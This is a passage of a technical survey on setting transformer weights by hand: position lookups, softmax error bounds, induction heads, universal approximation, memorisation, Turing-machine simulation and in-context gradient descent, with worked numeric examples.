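Binary codes need even fewer dimensions. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (Brösamle and Eckstein, 2026) uses them to encode positions. If every bit enters the query and the key as $+1$ or $-1$, the target position scores $b$ with a $b$-bit code, and any other position scores at most $b-2$ because at least one bit differs.

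The narrowest code here uses only the two numbers $j$ and $j^2$. With the stream holding $(v_i,i,i^2,q,1)$, the matrices are

$$W_Q=\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&0&1\end{bmatrix},\quad W_K=\begin{bmatrix}0&2&0&0&0\\0&0&-1&0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad W_V=\begin{bmatrix}1&0&0&0&0\end{bmatrix},$$

and the score is $2qj-j^2=q^2-(j-q)^2$. This is a parabola that peaks at $j=q$ and is lower by 1 at the two neighbouring positions. (Another constant-width code relies on layer normalisation, the subject of a later section.)

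| Code for position $j$ | Coordinates per code | When $N$ is a million | Score gap | Largest entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hot | $N$ | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Nearly orthogonal, $\epsilon=\tfrac14$ | grows as $\log N$ | 2,786 | at least ½ | about 0.02 |
| Binary, $\pm1$ | $\lceil\log_2N\rceil$ | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| Quadratic, $(j,j^2)$ | 2 | 2 | 1 | $10^{12}$ |

Hard attention makes all four lookups exact. Softmax does not, as the quadratic lookup shows for $q=3$ and five positions:

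| Position $j$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score $6j-j^2$ | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |
| Softmax weight | 0.010 | 0.208 | 0.564 | 0.208 | 0.010 |
| Weight with scores multiplied by 10 | under $10^{-17}$ | 0.00005 | 0.9999 | 0.00005 | under $10^{-17}$ |

If position 3 stores 1 and the others store 0, the head returns 0.56 instead of 1. Multiplying $W_Q$ by 10 multiplies the scores by 10 and raises the output to 0.9999.

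Quadratic scores fall so quickly with distance from the target that distant positions hardly matter, and the target keeps about 0.564 of the weight however long the string is. With one-hot codes, every wrong position scores only 1 less than the target, so the target's weight drops from 0.40 among five positions to 0.003 among a thousand.

But the quadratic code needs large numbers, which a real machine can't always represent exactly. Suppose $q=4{,}097$ and the machine rounds every product to 32-bit floating point. The target should score 16,785,409 and its two neighbours 16,785,408, but this format can't represent odd numbers of that size, so all three scores become 16,785,408. Rounding also raises the score of position 4,099 to the same number, so the head returns roughly the average of four values. Brösamle and Eckstein raise the same objection to earlier constructions, some of which fail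 at small context lengths even with 32-bit rounding.

A quadratic lookup can also turn a fraction back into a count. Suppose an averaging head has computed $C/i$, and $1/i$ is also available. The query $(C/i,\,1/i)$ gives the score $(2Cj-j^2)/i$, which still peaks at $j=C$. If each position stores its own number as its value, the head returns approximately $C$, provided $C$ is at least 1. But the gap between the highest score and the next shrinks to $1/i$, so the scores need a multiplier that grows with the sequence length.

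### The previous token

A head that copies the previous token looks up index $q=i-1$, so the quadratic score becomes $2(i-1)j-j^2$. The first position has no previous token, so it needs separate treatment. A designer can use the start marker or a special start token for this.

Another way to attend to position $i-1$ needs only the positional encoding $(-1)^i$, a causal mask and hard attention that breaks ties in favor of the rightmost position. One head uses the score $(-1)^j$ to select the last even position up to $i$, and a second uses $-(-1)^j$ to select the last odd one. Position $i-1$ is the even one if $i$ is odd and the odd one if $i$ is even, so the feed-forward layer chooses between the two heads' outputs by the parity of $i$, using the conditional from the previous section.

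The original transformer's sines and cosines also work, as a set of weight-writing exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread shows. Position $j$ has the code $(\cos\alpha j,\sin\alpha j)$, a point on a circle. If $W_Q$ rotates the code for position $i$ back by the angle $\alpha$, the score is

$$\cos\big(\alpha(i-1-j)\big),$$

which is largest at $j=i-1$. One frequency is not enough for long strings. With $\alpha=1$ radian, 44 steps are almost exactly seven full turns, so a position 44 tokens before the target scores 0.9998 against the target's 1. Adding the scores from several frequencies separates such positions.

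Heads of this type can be combined across layers. If a head in layer 1 copies the previous token into spare coordinates, a previous-token head in layer 2 can read those coordinates to get the token two places back. The exercises call this a virtual attention head because no single head attends that far.

Some transformers put position information directly into the attention score. Zhou and Lu (2026), in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, add a term to each key that depends only on the distance $i-j$. The score is $\Delta$ at one chosen distance and 0 at all others, so the gap between the chosen token and the rest is $\Delta$ at any sequence length. A distance of 1 selects the previous token. They give each head its own distance and use the heads to read from the queues of a simulated machine.

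One head can also fetch two tokens at once. vgel.me's *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)* describes a small working model that continues the pattern aabaab…, where the next letter is b only after two a's. The model encodes its five positions as one-hot vectors. Its query at position $i$ has 1,024 in coordinates $i-1$ and $i$, so from the second position onwards the last two tokens tie for the top score and get half the weight each. Since $W_V$ turns a into $1$ and b into $-1$, the head returns 1 after "aa" and 0 after "ab" or "ba". After division by $\sqrt8$, the top two scores exceed the others by about 362, so every other visible position gets roughly $3\times10^{-158}$ of the weight, which 32-bit arithmetic would round to zero.

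### How large the softmax error is, and how to remove it

Suppose one position has the highest score and leads all others by at least $\gamma$. Each of the other $n-1$ positions then has at most $e^{-\gamma}$ times the leader's weight, so together they hold less than $ne^{-\gamma}$. Hard attention would have given that weight to the leader. Adding up the differences over all positions counts the misplaced weight twice, once where it is missing and once where it landed:

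$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big|\mathrm{hardmax}(\mathbf{s})_j-\mathrm{softmax}(\mathbf{s})_j\big|\;\le\;2n\,e^{-\gamma}.$$

If no stored value exceeds $v_{\max}$ in size, the head's output is off by at most $2ne^{-\gamma}v_{\max}$. In the example with five positions and a gap of 10, the bound is 0.00045 and the actual error is 0.00018. With a gap of 1, the bound is 3.7, which is uninformative because the error can never exceed 2.

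The gap appears in an exponent, so a modest multiplier goes a long way. For strings of up to $N$ tokens, multiplying the queries by $\ln(8N)/\gamma$ brings the bound down to $\tfrac14$. When the original gap is 1, the multiplier is 9.0 for a thousand tokens and 15.9 for a million. If the stored value is a bit, the head now returns at most $\tfrac14$ for a 0 and at least $\tfrac34$ for a 1, and the feed-forward layer can finish the job with a one-step version of the staircase from the previous section:

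$$f(x)=2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac14)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-\tfrac34).$$

The lookup is therefore exact in real arithmetic, even though its attention step is only approximate. A one-hot token is a list of bits, so two units per coordinate restore any token from a finite alphabet.

Restoring a number takes a much larger network when the number has many possible values. Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* that a ReLU network with $\ell$ layers of width $m$ can round longer numbers to $p$ bits only if $(2m)^\ell\ge2^p$. For 20 bits, one layer needs at least 524,288 units. If the designer stores the 20 bits in separate coordinates, 40 units are enough.

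Finite precision can make the lookup exact with no rounding layer, as in the earlier half-precision example, where a gap of 18 was enough. Subtracting the highest score from every score, as implementations usually do, leaves softmax unchanged. The highest score's exponential is then 1 and the others are at most $e^{-\gamma}$. In the model of finite precision used by *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025), any exponential of at most $2^{-p}$ becomes zero. A gap of $p\ln2$ therefore makes softmax identical to hard attention at any length, because all the other exponentials are zero. Zhou and Lu also specify a finite-precision softmax, under which their heads select exactly the entry that hard attention would. In exact real arithmetic, the same weights would give the other entries a small amount of attention.

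Rounding small weights to zero breaks averaging over long strings, because every weight in such an average is small. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2025) draws on earlier results to show that unique-hard attention can simulate any softmax transformer with fixed precision, fixed width and bounded position codes. With masking as its only source of position information, unique-hard attention recognises just the star-free regular languages, which exclude the counting languages MAJORITY and PARITY. A designer who uses the same precision for all lengths can get exact lookups at every length, but not exact counts over long strings.

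### Simulating hard attention at every length

In real arithmetic, one set of transformer weights can't keep softmax focused on an arbitrary position as the input gets longer if the scores stay bounded. When every score lies between $-B$ and $B$, no position can receive more than $e^{2B}/n$ of the attention, where $n$ is the number of tokens. With $B=5$ and a million tokens, that is 2.2 per cent. Either the position codes or a multiplier on the scores has to grow with the length. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) multiplies all scores by $\log n$. If the chosen position's original score exceeds every other by at least $\gamma$, the other positions then receive less than $n^{1-\gamma}$ of the attention in total, which tends to zero if $\gamma > 1$.

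The position codes in the quadratic lookup contain $j^2$, so they grow with position. Yang and colleagues (2024) prove that if scores fall by at least $\gamma$ with each step away from the target, the output error is at most $4e^{-\gamma}v_{\max}$, with no factor of $n$. Multiplying the quadratic scores by 3 therefore keeps the error for a stored bit below 0.2 at every length, and $f$ removes this error.

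Unique-hard attention also has to break ties. For a rightmost tie-break, the paper replaces scores $s_j$ that have a gap of at least 1 with

$$\hat s_j=2\gamma n\,s_j+\gamma j.$$

Among tied positions, the rightmost now scores highest, by $\gamma$ per step of distance. A position that was behind by 1 is now behind by $2\gamma n$ before the second term is added, and that term can make up less than $\gamma n$ of the gap, so the position stays behind. The new scores fall by at least $\gamma$ per step away from the highest-scoring position, and the same error bound applies.

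The paper uses this device to translate linear temporal logic, a language for statements about positions in a sequence, into softmax transformers. The logic is convenient because masked unique-hard transformers recognise exactly the languages it can define. One of its operators is "$\phi$ since $\psi$", which holds if $\psi$ was true at some point and $\phi$ has been true from then until now. A head evaluates it by attending to the rightmost position where $\phi$ is false or $\psi$ is true, and checking whether $\phi$ and $\psi$ are both true there. Softmax attention computes the answer to within $\tfrac14$, and the feed-forward layer rounds it to exactly 0 or 1, so errors don't build up from layer to layer.

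Every masked unique-hard transformer therefore has a softmax counterpart that makes the same decisions at all lengths with fixed weights. The counterpart needs either a softmax temperature of $1/n$ or a position code that includes $n$. The paper argues that the factor of $n$ is about as small as it can be.

For average-hard attention, the general result gives a close approximation rather than an exact realisation, because averages can take more different values as the string grows and a feed-forward layer of fixed size can't round them back. Yang and colleagues show that if the gap shrinks like $1/n^k$, scaling up the scores by a factor of order $n^k\log n$ keeps the final error below any chosen tolerance of the form $1/n^c$. The constant in this factor grows exponentially with the number of layers.

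Multipliers of this size are implausibly large for weights. Some published constructions have gaps of order $1/n^3$, and $n^3\ln n$ is already about 7 billion at a thousand tokens. Brösamle and Eckstein avoid the problem by keeping the gaps wide. Their residual streams contain only $-1$, 0 and 1, and the binary position codes keep the scores well apart. The network's depth and width must grow with the logarithm of the context length, so no single network handles all lengths. But the weights stay small, and the 16-bit format bfloat16 is precise enough for activations and attention weights up to about $10^{38}$ tokens.

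### An induction head

An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and outputs the token that followed it. For example, given "…AB…A", it outputs B. The construction uses two attention layers, and a single layer can't replace them unless its size grows with the length of the string, as a later section explains.

The head has to search for one token but return the token after it. To make this possible, layer 1 copies each token into the next position. Layer 2 then attends to a position whose preceding token matches the current token, and returns the token at that position.

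Here is a version for the alphabet {A, B, C, D} and strings of up to $N$ tokens, without layer normalisation. Let $\mathbf{t}_j$ be the one-hot code of the token at position $j$, and let a start token with $\mathbf{t}_0=\mathbf{0}$ occupy position 0. The head in layer 1 is the quadratic lookup with its scores multiplied by 3:

$$\mathbf{q}_i=\begin{bmatrix}3(i-1)\\3\end{bmatrix},\qquad\mathbf{k}_j=\begin{bmatrix}2j\\-j^2\end{bmatrix},\qquad\mathbf{v}_j=\mathbf{t}_j.$$

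The previous position gets at least 90 per cent of the weight. The feed-forward layer applies $f$ to each of the four coordinates and writes the exact code of the previous token, $\mathbf{p}_i$, into an empty block. The head in layer 2 compares the current token with these codes, and adds a tie-break in favour of later positions:

$$\mathbf{q}_i=\begin{bmatrix}6N\,\mathbf{t}_i\\3\end{bmatrix},\qquad\mathbf{k}_j=\begin{bmatrix}\mathbf{p}_j\\j\end{bmatrix},\qquad\mathbf{v}_j=\mathbf{t}_j.$$

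The score is $3j$, plus $6N$ if the token before position $j$ equals the current token. Applying $f$ a second time makes the output an exact one-hot code. The network needs 23 coordinates, two heads and 16 hidden units.

The *Cookbook* illustrates the task with the string ACABDACDCA. With $N=10$, the two layers produce the following:

| Position | Token | Previous token (layer 1) | Visible positions whose previous token matches | Layer 2 attends to | Output |
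|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | start | none | 1 | A |
| 2 | C | A | none | 2 | C |
| 3 | A | C | 2 | 2 | C |
| 4 | B | A | none | 4 | B |
| 5 | D | B | none | 5 | D |
| 6 | A | D | 2, 4 | 4 | B |
| 7 | C | A | 3 | 3 | A |
| 8 | D | C | 6 | 6 | A |
| 9 | C | D | 3, 8 | 8 | D |
| 10 | A | C | 2, 4, 7 | 7 | C |

At position 10 the current token is A, and positions 2, 4 and 7 all come straight after an A. Their scores are 66, 72 and 81, while every other position scores 30 or less. Position 7 gets 99.99 per cent of the weight and holds a C, so the output is C.

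When a token has not occurred before, only the tie-break separates the scores, so the current position scores highest. At position 5 the scores are 0, 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15, counting the start token. The head puts 95 per cent of its weight on position 5, and rounding gives exactly D. The network therefore repeats a new token, as the *Cookbook* specifies, without extra components.

The weight $6N$ limits this network to inputs up to a maximum length. The translation from temporal logic produces a transformer that does the same task at every length, with a softmax temperature of $1/n$.

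Without the tie-break, all matching positions share the weight equally, so at position 10 the head returns $\tfrac23$ for C and $\tfrac13$ for B. The largest coordinate now corresponds to the symbol that has followed A most often rather than most recently. The *Cookbook* computes this variant by counting every pair of neighbouring symbols and comparing the counts.

The exercises in the Transformer Circuits Thread also include an induction head that works by pointer arithmetic. The first head attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token and retrieves its position code. The second head rotates that code forward by one step and attends to the resulting position. This design needs position codes that $W_V$ can read, so it doesn't work with rotary encodings, a common scheme that makes position available only to queries and keys. It is also more sensitive to repeated tokens. Suppose the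 current token occurred at positions 1 and 5 and the first head splits its weight equally between them. The average of the two codes can point to position 3, in which case the second head copies the token at position 4, which followed neither occurrence.

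## General theorems proved by constructing weights

Each network so far computes one chosen function. The same techniques can prove a theorem about a whole class of functions if the designer gives a procedure for writing down weights for any function in the class. The best-known such theorems cover continuous functions, finite datasets, Turing machines and least-squares regression. Some of the constructions are exact and others approximate, and a few of the networks are extremely large.

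### Approximating any continuous function

Yun, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2019) asked the question in their title, *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?*, and proved that the answer is yes. Their target functions take $n$ vectors of $d$ real numbers each and return $n$ vectors of the same size. A target must be continuous and zero outside a bounded region, and reordering its inputs must reorder its outputs in the same way. Adding a trainable position vector to each token removes the reordering condition. For every such function $f$ and every tolerance, there is a transformer $g$ whose distance from $f$ is within the tolerance, where

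$$d_p(f,g)=\Big(\int\|f(X)-g(X)\|_p^p\,dX\Big)^{1/p}$$

and $p$ is any finite number from 1 upwards. The layers are tiny, with two heads of size 1 and four hidden units. Only the number of layers grows.

The construction starts with feed-forward layers that round every coordinate down to a multiple of a small step $\delta$, which leaves finitely many possible inputs. Attention layers then give each token a code number that depends on the whole sequence. For example, the word "I" must get different codes in "I am happy" and "I am Bob". More feed-forward layers map each code to $f$'s output for that token.

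The middle stage is the hard one. Averaging the tokens doesn't give reliable codes, because two changes to a sequence can cancel out in the average. Yun and colleagues instead use hard attention to push selected tokens upwards. When tokens are single numbers $z_j$, a pair of heads with thresholds $b<b'$ can have the scores and values

$$s_{ij}=(z_i-b)\,z_j,\quad v_j=z_j\qquad\text{and}\qquad s'_{ij}=(z_i-b')\,z_j,\quad v'_j=-z_j.$$

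The first head returns the largest token in the sequence if $z_i$ is above $b$, and the smallest if $z_i$ is below $b$. The second head does the same with $b'$ and flips the sign. The two outputs cancel unless $z_i$ lies between the thresholds, when they sum to the maximum minus the minimum. There is one such layer for each grid value, from lowest to highest, and each layer raises the tokens with its value by $(\max-\min)/\delta$. A last layer adds $\delta^{-3}$ times the largest entry to every token.

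With two tokens and $\delta=\tfrac14$, the layers produce these codes:

| Tokens | After the shifts | Final codes |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.25 | 1, 3.25 | 209, 211.25 |
| 0, 0.5 | 2, 6.5 | 418, 422.5 |
| 0, 0.75 | 3, 9.75 | 627, 633.75 |
| 0.25, 0.5 | 1.25, 3.5 | 225.25, 227.5 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 2.25, 6.75 | 434.25, 438.75 |
| 0.5, 0.75 | 1.5, 3.75 | 241.5, 243.75 |

In the first row, the token 0 rises by $4\times0.25$ to 1. The token 0.25 is now the smallest, so it rises by $4\times0.75$ to 3.25. The last layer adds $64\times3.25=208$ to both tokens. All twelve codes in the table are different, so the token 0 has a different code for each partner.

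Several steps introduce error. Rounding replaces $f$ with a function that is constant on small cubes. Sequences with two identical tokens get no proper code, so the network returns zero for them, but their share of the grid goes to zero as $\delta$ shrinks. Softmax only approximates hard attention, and ReLU ramps only approximate the jumps in the rounding stage. Since the theorem bounds an error summed over the whole region, the network can still be badly wrong on a small part of it, such as the edges of the cubes.

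The number of layers grows in proportion to $n(1/\delta)^{dn}/n!$. For ten tokens with four coordinates each and $\delta=0.1$, the formula gives about $3\times10^{34}$, ignoring the constant factor. Yun and colleagues argue that this growth is unavoidable for a method that approximates $f$ by constants on cubes. If $f$ is merely continuous, the network has to store a separate output for every cube.

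The attention stage, at least, can be much smaller than the $\delta^{-d}+1$ attention layers that Yun and colleagues use, or 10,001 in this example. Kajitsuka and Sato (2023) proved in *Are Transformers with One Layer Self-Attention Using Low-Rank Weight Matrices Universal Approximators?* that a single attention layer with one head is enough, with a feed-forward network on each side. Their proof uses an exact result about finite datasets.

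### Memorising a finite dataset exactly

Suppose a dataset contains $N$ sequences of $n$ tokens, with a label for each token. A transformer memorises the dataset if its output equals the label for every token. The theorems assume that different tokens are at least some minimum distance apart, and that the same token in the same context always has the same label.

Kajitsuka and Sato first show that one layer of hard attention can't do this. For example, the input could be either 1, 2, 5, 6 or 1, 3, 4, 6, with no position information. A head's score is a constant times $z_iz_j$, so for the token 1 the head can return only the largest number, the smallest number or, if the constant is zero, the average of all four. These are 6, 1 and 3.5 in both sequences. The token 1 ends up with the same vector in both, however many heads the layer has, so the feed-forward layer can't give it two different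 labels.

Softmax gives every token some weight, which is a nuisance in an index lookup but helps here. If the score is $z_iz_j$ and the value is $z_j$, the token 1 retrieves 5.66 from the first sequence and 5.62 from the second. The head is computing the Boltzmann operator,

$$\mathrm{boltz}(\mathbf a)=\frac{\sum_j a_je^{a_j}}{\sum_m e^{a_m}}.$$

Kajitsuka and Sato prove that this number differs between sequences if all distinct entries are more than $2\ln n+3$ apart, which the designer can arrange by scaling up the weights. One softmax head with query, key and value matrices of rank 1 therefore gives every token a code for its context, provided no token occurs twice in a sequence. Trainable position vectors handle repeats. A feed-forward layer with one hidden layer maps the codes to labels. The network has $4(s+d)+d(2nN+d)$ weights, where $s$ is the head size.

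The memorisation is exact only in real arithmetic, because the codes can be extremely close together. For sequences of five tokens drawn from the numbers 1 to 10, the proof guarantees only a gap with more than three million zeros after the decimal point before the first nonzero digit. Actual gaps may be much larger, as in the example above. Training can also find usable solutions of this type. Kajitsuka and Sato trained a one-layer model with rank-1 attention on CoNLL-2003, a dataset for labelling names in text, and it reached 98.7 per cent accuracy on its training data after 800 passes.

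Later work also tracks the number of bits. *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (Kajitsuka and Sato, 2024) puts a feed-forward network before the attention layer, which then only has to average. This network replaces each token with a number chosen so that different sequences have different sums. Powers of $n+1$ would work, since the sum written in base $n+1$ lists how often each token occurs. Those numbers are too long to be efficient, so the proof uses shorter ones. It assigns them to at most $N$ tokens, because counting $N$ well-chosen tokens is always enough to tell $N$ sequences apart.

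If only the last token of each sequence has a label, the resulting network has width 14 and about $\sqrt N$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, and this count hardly depends on the length of the sequences. No transformer of this type can fit the labels with fewer than order $\sqrt N$ parameters. Labelling every token takes about $\sqrt{nN}$ parameters, and the bottleneck is then the feed-forward layers rather than attention. Kajitsuka and Sato prove that this count is close to optimal for hard attention, but they leave the question open for softmax.

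A hand-built construction can store a million yes-or-no labels in about a thousand parameters by giving each parameter about a thousand bits, for a total of about a million bits. Parameters in ordinary models have far fewer bits. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites an estimate that trained GPT-style models memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a million labels need roughly 280,000 parameters.

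Other versions of the problem require different numbers of parameters. *Next-token prediction capacity* (2024) studies one-layer decoders that must reproduce the next-token statistics of a dataset as closely as any model could. With suitable smooth activations such as GELU, these decoders need a number of parameters proportional to the number of distinct contexts times the vocabulary size.

*Standard Transformers Achieve the Minimax Rate in Nonparametric Regression with $C^{s,\lambda}$ Targets* (2026) gives explicit limits on the size of the weights in its context-coding network. For a million sequences of 100 tokens with 64 coordinates each, in which the longest token vector is 100 times the minimum distance between tokens, the limit is about 42 for the attention weights and about $2\times10^{19}$ for the feed-forward weights. The attention limit is small because it grows only logarithmically.

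### Simulating a Turing machine one token at a time

A transformer with a fixed number of layers does a fixed number of steps before it produces a token. It can do more if it generates intermediate tokens and reads them back, which is called chain of thought. With enough of these tokens, a transformer can run any program. The proofs construct weights that make the transformer simulate a Turing machine, which has a finite set of states and a head that moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time.

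A transformer can't overwrite its earlier tokens, so it has nowhere to keep an up-to-date copy of the Turing machine's tape. Each new token records only the machine's state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved in a single step. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer has to compute the head's position and then find the last step that wrote there.

For example, here is a machine that adds 1 to a binary number, running on 011. In state R it moves right to the end of the number. In state C it moves left, turning each 1 into 0, until it reaches a 0, which it turns into 1.

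| Step | State | Cell | Symbol read | Source of that symbol | Symbol written | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | 1 | 0 | input | 0 | right |
| 2 | R | 2 | 1 | input | 1 | right |
| 3 | R | 3 | 1 | input | 1 | right |
| 4 | R | 4 | blank | never written | blank | left |
| 5 | C | 3 | 1 | step 3 | 0 | left |
| 6 | C | 2 | 1 | step 2 | 0 | left |
| 7 | C | 1 | 0 | step 1 | 1 | halt |

The tape now reads 100. If the machine went back to cell 3, it would need the 0 from step 5, not the 1 from step 3, so the lookup must return the latest match.

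Pérez, Barceló and Marinkovic (2021), in *Attention is Turing Complete*, built this simulation in an encoder-decoder transformer, in which one stack of layers reads the input and another writes the output. Their network has one encoder layer and three decoder layers. For a machine with $|Q|$ states and $|\Sigma|$ symbols, the vectors have $2|Q|+4|\Sigma|+11$ coordinates. To produce the token for the next step, the decoder works as follows:

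1. The feed-forward part of the first layer applies the machine's rules. It turns the current state and symbol into the new state, the symbol to write and the move.
2. A head in the second layer averages all the moves so far, counting right as $+1$ and left as $-1$. The result is the head's displacement divided by the number of steps. Before step 5 in the example, the average is $(1+1+1-1)/4=\tfrac12$, so the head is two cells to the right of where it started.
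3. A head in the third layer attends to the last step at which the machine was on that cell and copies the symbol written there. If there was no such step, the head is set up to return the immediately preceding step instead. The machine moves at every step, so that answer can only mean that the cell is new, and the network reads a blank.

While the machine is still reading its input for the first time, the first layer fetches each symbol from the encoder.

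In this idealised setting the simulation is exact, and one network handles inputs of every length. But it requires hard attention, rational numbers of unlimited precision and a position code containing $i$, $1/i$ and $1/i^2$. It also uses $-|\mathbf q\cdot\mathbf k|$ as the attention score instead of the usual dot product. Pérez and colleagues note that transformers with fixed precision are not Turing complete.

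*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) simplified the architecture to a decoder with ordinary dot-product scores, which works even without positional encodings. The decoder produces one token per machine step, plus the tokens of the answer. For an input of length $n$ and $t$ steps, where $t$ is at most polynomial in $n$, the numbers need only order $\log(n+t)$ bits. The averaging attention head still gives the tape head's position as a fraction $c/i$, so the same cell has different values at different steps. Layer normalisation removes this dependence on $i$ by turning the pair $(c/i,1/i)$ into a unit vector that depends only on $c$. Two such vectors have a dot product of 1 exactly when the cells match.

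Merrill and Sabharwal need three changes to the standard transformer: attention is average-hard, a position can't attend to itself, and each sublayer may apply a linear map to its input before normalising it. Their construction, combined with an upper bound of the kind in the next section, shows that these transformers, with polynomially many tokens, recognise exactly the languages that a Turing machine can decide in polynomial time.

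The required precision is modest in theory but already a problem on real hardware. The score between cells $q$ and $k$ is

$$\frac{qk+1}{\sqrt{(q^2+1)(k^2+1)}},$$

so a head looking for cell 100 gives cell 101 a score of 0.999999995. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to 1, and the head can no longer tell the two cells apart. Softmax makes things harder still, because it would need an enormous multiplier to separate such close scores.

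### One step of gradient descent in a linear attention layer

Language models can often pick up a pattern from examples in their input without any change to their weights, which is called in-context learning. Von Oswald and colleagues set the weights of an attention layer by hand so that it does this for linear regression, by performing exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples.

Let the examples be $(\mathbf x_j,y_j)$ for $j=1,\dots,N$, and let the model predict $\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x$. The least-squares loss is

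$$L(\mathbf w)=\frac1{2N}\sum_{j=1}^N(\mathbf w\cdot\mathbf x_j-y_j)^2.$$

One gradient step of size $\eta$ from $\mathbf w=\mathbf0$ gives the weight $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_j y_j\mathbf x_j$. The prediction for a new input $\mathbf x_q$ is therefore

$$\sum_{j=1}^N\frac{\eta}{N}\,(\mathbf x_q\cdot\mathbf x_j)\,y_j.$$

This already looks like attention, with $\mathbf x_q\cdot\mathbf x_j$ as the score and $y_j$ as the value. The only thing missing is a softmax, so the construction uses linear attention, which Dutta, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence of Universal Simulators of Attention*, list among the faster alternatives to the usual kind. It multiplies each value by its raw score and adds up the results:

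$$\mathbf a_i=\sum_j(\mathbf q_i\cdot\mathbf k_j)\,\mathbf v_j.$$

When $x$ is a single number, each example is a token $(x_j,y_j)$ and the question is a token $(x_q,0)$. The weights are

$$W_Q=W_K=\begin{bmatrix}1&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_V=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&-\eta/N\end{bmatrix}.$$

Take the points (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.2. The lower-right entry of $W_V$ is then $-0.1$. For a question at $x=3$, the head computes:

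| Token | Score | Second coordinate of the value | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| (2, 4) | 6 | −0.4 | −2.4 |
| (3, 0) | 9 | 0 | 0 |

The sum is $-3$, and the output layer flips the sign to give the prediction 3. Calculating the prediction directly gives the same result. The gradient at 0 is $-(1\cdot2+2\cdot4)/2=-5$, so the new weight is $0.2\times5=1$ and the prediction is $1\times3=3$.

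The points lie on the line $y=2x$, so the right answer is 6 and one step gets halfway there. The minus sign in $W_V$ lets stacked layers take more steps. After the first layer, the residual connection has replaced each $y_j$ with that example's remaining error, here 1 and 2. A second layer with the same weights adds another gradient step and predicts 4.5, and a third predicts 5.25. From the second layer on, a mask has to hide the question token from the sum, because its second coordinate is no longer zero.

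In real arithmetic, this construction is exact for all real inputs, which is a stronger guarantee than memorising a finite set. It can be exact because linear attention multiplies numbers that come from the data. *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* uses GELU layers to multiply in its regression construction, so its products are only approximate. The weight $\eta/N$ depends on the number of examples, $N$. If the designer fixes this weight at 0.1, the layer still performs an exact gradient step for any $N$, but on half the total squared error instead of half the average.

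The construction doesn't work with softmax attention. Suppose a softmax head has the same queries and keys, uses $y_j$ as its value and ignores the question token. Its output is a weighted average of 2 and 4, so it always lies between them. The head returns 3.91 at $x=3$ and 2.09 at $x=-3$, but the gradient step predicts $-3$ at $x=-3$.

Two softmax heads can still approximate the linear head. One head multiplies the scores by a small number $\epsilon$ and the other by $-\epsilon$, and both include a start token with value zero and a large score $C$. The start token takes nearly all the attention, so each example gets a weight of about $e^{-C}(1\pm\epsilon s_j)$. Subtracting the second head's output from the first's and multiplying by $e^C/(2\epsilon)$ gives approximately $\sum_js_jv_j$. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $C=10$, the prediction in the example is 3.001. However, the multiplier is about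 1.1 million, which also magnifies rounding errors by that factor.

### What the proofs assume, and recent attempts to assume less

Few of these theorems describe a transformer that anyone would actually run:

| Construction | Guarantee | Normalisation | Attention | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous functions, Yun and colleagues | approximate | omitted | softmax imitating hard attention | real numbers |
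| Memorisation by one softmax head, Kajitsuka and Sato | exact on the dataset | omitted | softmax | real numbers |
| Memorisation by averaging, Kajitsuka and Sato | exact on the dataset | omitted | uniform averaging | about $\sqrt N$ bits per parameter |
| Turing machines, Pérez and colleagues | exact | omitted | hard | unlimited |
| Turing machines, Merrill and Sabharwal | exact for polynomially many steps | required, in a modified form | average-hard | grows as $\log(n+t)$ |
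| Gradient step, von Oswald and colleagues | exact for all real inputs | omitted | linear | real numbers |

The Turing-machine results have advanced the most. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* keeps a single set of weights and replaces hard attention with softmax. It covers strings over a one-letter alphabet directly, but needs relative position encodings for arbitrary languages. According to a comparison by Brösamle and Eckstein, the number of tokens grows exponentially with the number of machine steps, and the precision grows linearly with the number of steps.

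Brösamle and Eckstein's low-precision softmax construction from 2026 makes the opposite trade. It needs only a number of tokens proportional to the Turing machine's steps plus the input length, but its parameter count grows as $(\log\hat t)^3$, where $\hat t$ is a time limit chosen in advance. Earlier constructions use averages that need too much precision, so this transformer regularly writes out the head's position in binary and adds up only the moves since then. It then uses binary search, with one layer per bit, to find the latest step at which the head was on the cell it needs.

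They also tested which kind of theory better predicts what trained models do. Six-layer models learned to imitate a Sudoku-solving algorithm, but did badly on long solutions when the training data included examples of up to 16,384 tokens. The older constructions suggest that more precision would help, and the new one suggests a larger model. Switching from 16-bit to 32-bit activations made almost no difference, but increasing the layers from six to eight solved the problem. This is one task, and the researchers say their theorems still overestimate what transformers learn on others.

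Dutta and colleagues use average-hard attention to reproduce softmax attention exactly. Their network takes another attention layer's matrices and an input, and returns that layer's output. They write it in RASP, a small programming language that describes transformer computations. RASP allows any arithmetic on a single position's values, including the exponentials in softmax. An ordinary ReLU layer can only approximate an exponential, so the result is exact in RASP but doesn't directly give exact weights for a standard transformer.

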